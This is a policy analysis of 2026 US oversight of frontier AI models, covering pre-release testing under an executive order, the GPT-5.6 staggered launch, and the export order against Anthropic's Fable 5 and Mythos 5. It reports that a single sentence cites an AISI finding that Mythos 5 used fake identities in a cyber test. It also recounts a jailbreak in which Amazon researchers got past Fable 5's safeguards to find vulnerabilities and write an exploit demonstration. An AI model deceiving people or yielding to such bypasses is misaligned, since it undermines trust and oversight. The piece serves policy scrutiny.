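CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards and some joint research. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. If a model only refuses their requests, evaluators learn little about what it could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

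Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach. On its first day in office, the administration had scrapped a Biden-era rule that made companies submit safety tests to the government.

### What the executive order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after weeks of argument inside the administration about how strict it should be. An early draft provided for government access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days.

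The order applies to "covered frontier models", which are those that reach a classified threshold. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop secret tests for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. Since the tests cover only cyber capabilities, the order would not apply to a model whose only dangerous capabilities were in biology.

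The order does not name CAISI, which has the testing agreements. It provides for consulting the Commerce Department through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI and AISI still published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the pause either was short or did not apply to foreign models.

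Under the order, developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it "to other trusted partners". Press reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but the public may wait longer, because the partners get the model first and the order sets no limit on how long they have it to themselves. Developers and the government "collaborate" to choose these partners, aiming to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

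The order does not specify whether officials should spend their 30 days testing a model or using it to defend federal systems. It states only that terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure will apply. If the nondisclosure terms stopped an agency from reporting a flaw to the software's vendor, early access would help only with software that the agency could fix on its own.

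A separate part of the order, on critical infrastructure, gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. These may include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The company programmes reached such organisations last, so they are a sensible target. But the order provides no new money. Its only provision on grants is for officials to look for existing funds for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, although detection is already faster than repair. An instruction to widen federal hiring of security specialists may help more with repairs.

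### The clause against licensing

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, therefore interprets the framework as relying on incentives to take part, with no government approval needed for release. Just Security notes that the president could not lawfully have imposed a licence without statutory authority, and predicts that courts would quickly stop an attempt.

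The clause protects developers less than it appears. It limits only its own section, and the order elsewhere preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's newest models. The order also says that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced to wait for approval could not sue for breach of the clause, though it could challenge the government under some other law.

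Just Security's reassurance has a weakness. Courts can strike down a permit requirement, but they have little to rule on when a company voluntarily agrees to a request to hold back a model because it fears what might happen if it refuses.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked the company to restrict the launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested it. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release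 after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials also hoped to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile states could use the model.

On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 organisations. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that the company did not disclose their names or what kinds of organisations they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch for that day.

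OpenAI's own tests suggested less danger than the government's request did. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source code underlying Chrome. Sol did not combine them into a complete working attack, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" level in its safety policy. OpenAI conceded that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The government's threshold is classified and was unfinished at the time, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5.6 would have counted as a covered model.

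OpenAI has given three accounts of how customers got access. Altman wrote in a staff memo, quoted by The Information, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". OpenAI's public statement was milder, saying that it had told the government who the participants were. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said it supplied names and officials gave feedback. All three accounts can be true if OpenAI left out anyone officials objected to. None of them mentions a criterion for approval or a way to appeal.

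CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and the general launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

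The official was right about the law. But OpenAI changed its launch on request and released the model only after the extra tests were over. It also said it did not want this process to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them. OpenAI probably would not have written that if it had felt free to ignore the request.

The 13-day wait itself probably did little harm to defenders. Sol does little advanced security work with its ordinary safeguards on, so customers who had to wait mainly lost help with reviewing code and writing patches. An older model could give them some of that help.

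The government's choice of what to restrict is harder to explain. OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber four days before the preview. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the updated model reproduced 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym test, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was then under the export order. OpenAI checks who uses GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Anthropic also checked Mythos users, so these checks do not seem to explain why officials treated the models differently. Neither the White House nor OpenAI answered Axios' questions about the difference.

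### Who chose the partners?

On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was taking over decisions about which organisations could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to that report, as relayed in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists for both Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval. Quartz (2026) adds that a new programme called Gold Eagle would be the central body to grant or refuse that approval. The White House repeated that it does not approve releases and that companies deal with it voluntarily.

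CNBC relied on unnamed sources, and the official documents only partly support their account. Both the executive order and the White House's announcement describe Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for software flaws, with no role in choosing partners. A separate section of the order, on frontier models, provides for the government to help choose partners. The sources may have confused these two roles, or the administration may have assigned both to the same officials.

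Judging by later company rules, the government probably does not choose all the users of restricted models, but it has a say over those with the fewest restrictions. Since October, Anthropic has reviewed applications for the top tier of its verification programme together with the US government. That tier would hardly need its own rule if officials had to approve every partner. The government had also opposed an expansion of Glasswing in the spring, before the order existed.

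A government has reasonable grounds for wanting a say in who gets access, because its intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign service or that spies have already got into the applicant's network. A developer has no way to find this out alone. Such knowledge would justify objecting to particular applicants, but officials would need some published basis for choosing which of two sound applicants goes first, since that choice gives one an advantage over its rivals.

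### The clearinghouse

The published plan for Gold Eagle addresses duplicate scanning and reporting, a problem that the company programmes helped to create. Dozens of organisations with similar models may scan the same popular software and send its maintainers the same findings. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, confirms which flaws are real, decides which matter most and helps distribute the patches.

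The Treasury hosts the AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, and that infrastructure companies and open-source organisations had helped to build it.

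The clearinghouse could help defenders more than any other part of the order, because so many known flaws are still unrepaired. A volunteer who gets one confirmed report with a suggested patch can act sooner than one who gets twenty unchecked reports of the same bug. But the White House said the clearinghouse would use existing authorities and resources, and it published no figures on how many flaws had been received or repaired. Sorting the reports well will help only up to a point without funding for more people to work through them.

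Collecting details of so many unrepaired flaws in one place also creates a security risk. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) pointed out that the announcement did not explain how the clearinghouse would protect this information, how private companies would join or which rules would govern sharing. A bank would want answers before reporting a weakness in its own payment system. It might also worry that its regulators, some of whom work for the Treasury, would hold the report against it.

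### A framework that only participants can read

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework for early access. They finished on time, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

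Officials went through the text with companies on 4 August, and those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The companies included Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that outsiders could not tell which "trusted partners" would get models early, or whether a foreign government could be one. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

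Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy around the White House's AI model evaluation framework "baffling", in a post quoted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a coalition of groups from the left and right asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. It was still secret in mid-October.

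Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to score just under the threshold. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, raised this danger in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A public list of the attacks that worry the NSA would also interest foreign spies. But the government could keep the tests classified and still publish the deadlines, the rules for choosing partners and the way a developer can object to a decision, since neither reason applies to them.

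The secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that mostly big firms have read the rules and that open-source developers were largely left out. A small developer that hasn't seen the framework cannot plan a launch around a possible 30-day wait as OpenAI can. However, Forlini reports that several smaller companies came to the August meeting, and the White House said it was talking to "many more" firms than the three largest developers. Early release to selected partners also makes little sense for open-weight models, since anyone will soon be able to download the weights.

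### The September accord

In late September, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the plan also includes board oversight.

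The accord concerns how companies supervise themselves, so it supplements the access framework. Better internal controls could still affect access if officials came to trust a company's own tests enough to shorten theirs. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but considers other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

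### Early warning or licensing

The best argument for government review is that it gives officials warning. If CAISI or the NSA learns three weeks before launch that a model can break a common type of firewall, the vendor can prepare a patch and CISA can tell agencies which systems to take offline. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cites a similar proposal from Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that would need no new law. Developers would agree to show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, and the government would respond through its existing channels.

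The same institute accepts early warning but opposes giving the government the power to block releases, because later administrations would inherit it as a tool of political power. In principle, an agency can test a model and call a vendor while the developer keeps to its launch date, unless the tests find something serious. In June, before the tests were complete, officials asked OpenAI to wait. Their public statements gave no example of a threat that the extra time uncovered.

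Many critics think the US already has a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) wants federal defenders to get models early, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up a preapproval process that is voluntary in name only, and cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics from FAI, makes the fullest case. It argues that the export order against Anthropic acts as a threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI's consent two weeks later was therefore hardly voluntary.

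The timing fits that argument, but there are other possible explanations. OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before the export order, and it had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with them. The clearest test would come if a developer refused a request and launched anyway. Until then, nobody can know what the government would do, and a cautious company will assume the worst. Such an uncertain threat can restrain developers about as well as a licensing requirement, but without the published criteria and appeals that licensing usually includes.

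Not every review led to restrictions. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and Forlini's account mentions no limits on that launch. This is how a voluntary testing scheme should work, but it is only one case, and officials may have thought the model less dangerous than others.

The charge of favouritism rests mostly on what the rules would allow. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee, or delaying one company's model while letting a rival backed by the president's family go ahead. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a developer in a court dispute with the Pentagon has good reason to want written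 criteria. Such criteria would also let outsiders judge decisions like the unexplained difference in treatment between GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5.

### When a review delays defenders

A review delays defenders only if it holds back a model that the developer would otherwise have released. Developers spend weeks strengthening safeguards before a launch. If officials test the model during those weeks, the release isn't delayed and federal defenders may get a head start. A review that starts after the developer has finished makes everyone else wait longer for the model.

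The table shows how many days a defender would have to spare if finding a flaw takes one month, patching it takes two, and attackers get an equivalent model four months after the planned launch. It assumes that the government uses its full 30 days and lets federal agencies use the model to defend their systems during that time. It also assumes that after a review, ordinary customers wait 13 days longer than trusted partners, as they did for GPT-5.6.

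| Defender | No review | Review during the developer's own tests | Review after those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency with access | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Trusted partner | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Ordinary customer | 30 | 17 | −13 |

A late review gives the federal agency no more than an ordinary launch would, and it makes the others wait. With a seven-month lead over attackers, every figure rises by 90 days and stays positive, so the timing of the review matters most when open-weight models are close behind.

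GPT-5.6 came closest to the middle column because officials had been seeing the model for about a month before the preview. It is less clear whether any agency used that month to repair its systems.

The calculation depends on rival developers keeping to their own schedules while an American launch is delayed. It also leaves out attackers who use commercial models. The delay hinders them because they cannot misuse a model that is not yet on sale, and if officials find a serious jailbreak during the review, the delay makes everyone safer. Ordinary defenders still lose time when a review finds nothing important. The government could limit that loss by starting early, stopping as soon as its tests are complete, and letting vendors and incident responders use the model in the meantime.

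### What Congress might change

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They would write into law a power that critics believe the White House already exercises informally.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made large developers publish a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements and undergo an independent audit every year. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than the executive order by requiring approval before release. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, a right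 to go to court and perhaps a congressional override.

A law with public criteria would address much of the complaint about secrecy, but it would not necessarily get models to defenders sooner. A developer can now refuse a 30-day review, at least in theory. Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, it would have to wait for a decision, and so would any hospital or water company that wanted the model. The length of the review and the exceptions for defenders would then matter as much as the right to appeal.

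## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's newest models

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general sale and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, with immediate effect, to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was switching off both models for all customers, including Americans.

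The order lasted 18 days. Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations on 26 June. He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) states that the US had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

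The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs an export licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent them to chip firms about particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic named no buyer and covered exports to "any destination worldwide" and to any foreign person "wherever located", in the wording that News Times (2026) took from Bloomberg.

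The second phrase applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil is exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners, but an Indian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa does. Some of Anthropic's own researchers also counted as foreigners.

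Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes, which left Anthropic little time to find a way. Mythos 5 had few enough users that Anthropic might have sorted them by nationality within a week or two, but each partner would still have had to keep its foreign staff from using the model.

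Lutnick's second letter removed that problem. It exempted the approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If the first letter had included the same exemption, American defenders could have kept access to Mythos 5 throughout.

### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's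 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason. But the regulation concerns specific countries, and the order also covered organisations elsewhere, such as a hospital in Leeds or a bank in Sydney.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A user abroad sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but the model stays on the servers. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked this power.

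Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply Commerce could make. Access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because a rival can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but exempts the machine-readable version, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing the machine-readable version a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make access to the model one.

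Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government, though he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought Commerce could plausibly treat dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, as controlled technology. This would justify controlling those outputs, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block them. The legal argument therefore depends on how serious the reported flaw was.

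The courts had little time to consider this. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. In late July, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) still described the law as unsettled.

BIS still has the power to issue such orders. S&P Global (2026) reported that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the June executive order. He also said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so in this respect BIS faces fewer checks when it shuts down a model than when it approves a single shipment.

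### The disputed flaw

Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and competes with it. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, relayed the finding to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Kessler would not confirm this and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

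The government has not published its technical case. Rozenshtein summarises the fullest account of it, which comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its first statement, it said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. These results suggest that attackers could still get everything in the Amazon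 report from other models after Fable 5 was switched off.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had much to gain from the outcome. Its first statement also left out the exploit demonstration, the part most likely to worry an official. But some outside specialists agreed with the company. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they involved defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the problem did not appear unique to Anthropic.

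The comparison with other models doesn't fully answer the government's concern, though. If someone gets past the safeguards of a three-day-old model once, it is reasonable to ask what else could get through, even if the first result is harmless. Anthropic responds that it deliberately set the safeguards to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It says the Amazon technique unblocked only requests within this margin, exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and did not work as a general bypass.

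CAISI was the obvious body to test that answer. Kessler indicated that the government's risk assessment came from CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI has tested both the old and the new safeguards and considers them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the order is hard to explain on technical grounds.

A flaw in Fable 5 is also a poor reason for suspending Mythos 5. Mythos had fewer safeguards by design, so its users didn't need a jailbreak. The danger with Mythos was that the wrong people would get an account, and at least one rumour concerned this. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists three competing explanations for the order: the jailbreak, Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon, and the rumour, which was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South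 Korean telecoms company without White House permission. He doubts that anyone will ever know which was decisive.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5 and blocks dangerous ones. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes those requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so Fable 5 became slightly less useful to people repairing their own software than it was before they lost access.

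Neither side announced any change concerning foreign nationals, the subject of the original order. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide without a nationality check. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was still unclear how Anthropic had met the department's concerns on this point.

Personal relations may have helped. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed out of the talks, and that this reduced friction. If so, the talks were about more than a classifier's performance.

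Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

- **Early access.** For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, officials will get expanded access before release, both to the model and to its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test.
- **Information.** Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, send them its threat reports before publication and take part in the new vulnerability clearinghouse.
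- **Research.** It will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- **Common standards.** It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Parts of this continued existing practice, since the US government and AISI had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. That testing did not prevent the order. Early access lets officials object before customers depend on a model, but it does not guarantee that they will raise every objection in time.

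A more original proposal is a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. An agreed scale would have given officials and Anthropic something specific to argue about in June, but the developers drafting it have an interest in where the threshold for government action is set.

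### Who lost access

| Users | What they lost | When it came back |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 customers worldwide | Fable 5; older Claude models still worked | From 1 July |
| More than 100 approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Other Glasswing members, including those abroad | Mythos 5 | After 30 June, with no general date announced |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered | By September |

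*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the first approval covered more than 100 organisations. About 200 had been using some version of Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June, so the approval left many out. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

The order did not cover Mythos Preview, the April version, so early Glasswing members were better off. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* cites Bloomberg's finding that several companies still had access to it, though only Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed this publicly. CISA apparently kept access too, while testers at the NSA lost Mythos 5. An agency that had been slow to upgrade was therefore better protected than one that had switched entirely to the newest version.

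For most defenders, then, the loss was the difference between Mythos 5 and the best model they still had.

### Documented harm

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter that Stamos organised, asking the administration to reverse the order. SC Media reports that the letter went to Lutnick and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on the Sunday after the shutdown. Within days of the order, the signatories and other critics predicted that developers would strip useful security abilities out of their models to avoid the same treatment, leaving defenders worse equipped than their attackers.

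Legion LegalTech made the clearest claim of actual loss. It has employees in Canada, and according to Rasser it told the court that losing Fable 5 was making its business less viable. But Legion sells legal software and was not using the model to protect a public service. No public account identifies an attack that succeeded, or a dangerous flaw that went unfixed, because of the order.

The calm of June 2026 is weak evidence that the order was harmless. If an intruder used a flaw in July that Mythos 5 would have found in June, probably nobody would discover the connection, and an organisation that did might well keep quiet. But the models had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to rely on them. A similar order against a model that agencies had used for a year would do far more damage, and the calm in June is little evidence of what would happen in that case.

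### Mythos outside the United States

Ending the export controls removed the licence requirement but did not immediately restore access to Mythos 5 abroad. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government about its remaining domestic and international partners, so foreign organisations were still waiting for the two to agree.

ENISA's case is the best documented. Anthropic offered the agency access around the start of June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost the offer within days because of the order. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

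The order accounts for only 18 days of those three months. Techzine attributes much of the rest to negotiations over the kind and extent of access, which had begun in late May. OpenAI provided access much faster. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. By then, at least, US policy did not prevent an American developer from supplying a European agency quickly.

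ENISA also got a model that was already out of date, because Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5.1 to a small group that included neither ENISA nor AISI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) points out that Anthropic gave no reason and did not connect the decision with AISI's July report that Mythos 5 had used fake identities in a cyber test. There is also no public evidence that US officials asked for the exclusion. A foreign institute cannot tell from the outside whether a company chose to exclude it or a government asked the company to, and it would need to know which before it could respond.

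Foreign agencies have had another way to get access since October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened Mythos 5.1 and later models to applications. Anthropic does not state that applicants must be American, though US officials still have a say over the top tier. The company has not said how many organisations outside the United States have been given access to the newest version.

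### Should a government be able to withdraw a model?

There is a good case for giving governments some emergency power. If criminals found a general way past the safeguards of a Mythos-class model and began using the model to attack hospitals, defenders would have lost their whole head start. The developer might hesitate to shut down its best-selling product over evidence it disputed. A hosted model is unusually easy to recall, since the company can switch it off everywhere in an evening.

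Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process, and Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay earlier that month. The dispute is over how officials should use that power.

Commerce published no standard before it acted. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, sets out twelve questions that four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick on 18 June. The members asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return. Developers would need the answers to avoid a similar order, and defenders would need them to judge how long an outage might last. Calls for clearer rules did not persuade Kessler, who told the House committee that he did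 not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Rasser proposes a law to replace this improvisation. An independent agency, built on CAISI, would have 72 hours to check a specific claim about a model and could then order a temporary remedy. It would have to give written reasons within 30 days, a court could review them, and the order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. The remedy would have to match the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and closer monitoring, while a serious one might justify restricting the model to vetted users.

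Under such a law, the June case might have ended within days. The agency could have run Amazon's technique on Fable 5, given the same tasks to other models and compared the results. Seventy-two hours would probably have been enough, since the agency would have been checking one claim against tests it had done before launch. An acute threat could still justify a shutdown during the check, but defenders would know when the next decision was due.

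The weak point is CAISI itself, which has about 30 staff. The Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter, can dismiss its director at will. Rasser proposes fixed terms, protected funding and published findings. These would help, though a president determined to punish a company could still appoint a sympathetic head. Foreign users would also benefit less from the law than American ones. A US court might hear a complaint from Anthropic or Legion, but a health ministry abroad would still depend on a decision made in Washington, though it would get better notice.

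The other main criticism is that withdrawing American models sends users to Chinese ones. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the order taught foreign governments and businesses to treat dependence on American AI as a risk. It notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model anyone could run without fear of borders, and that Japan's Sakana advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. It also cites OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

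That evidence supports less than they claim. Most of the rise on OpenRouter must have come before the order, and low prices are an obvious alternative explanation. Z.ai could not have built GLM-5.2 so quickly in response to Lutnick's letter, though it could have adjusted its advertising. The order did strengthen the case for keeping an open-weight model in reserve, because foreign officials could then point to a real loss of access instead of a hypothetical one.

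Open-weight models also limit what an emergency power can achieve. In June, no open-weight model was known to match Mythos 5, so a recall could deny attackers its most advanced abilities. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably in AISI's tests, and anyone could download it. Withdrawing Mythos 5 at that point would have taken it from vetted defenders while attackers kept a model about as good.

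## Britain's early access to US models, and the argument that regulation would endanger it

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Unlike the June export order, this was a request, and Britain got its access back within weeks. In December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said he opposed a law requiring tests before release because Britain might lose access to frontier models.

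### What AISI gets and what it offers

Under the voluntary arrangement, a developer lets AISI's staff use a new model before launch. They measure what it can do, try to get past its safeguards and tell the developer what they found. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from April, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models and suggested mitigations to the companies. In a May debate published by Westminster Brief, a minister called AISI one of the only labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before deployment, including on Mythos.

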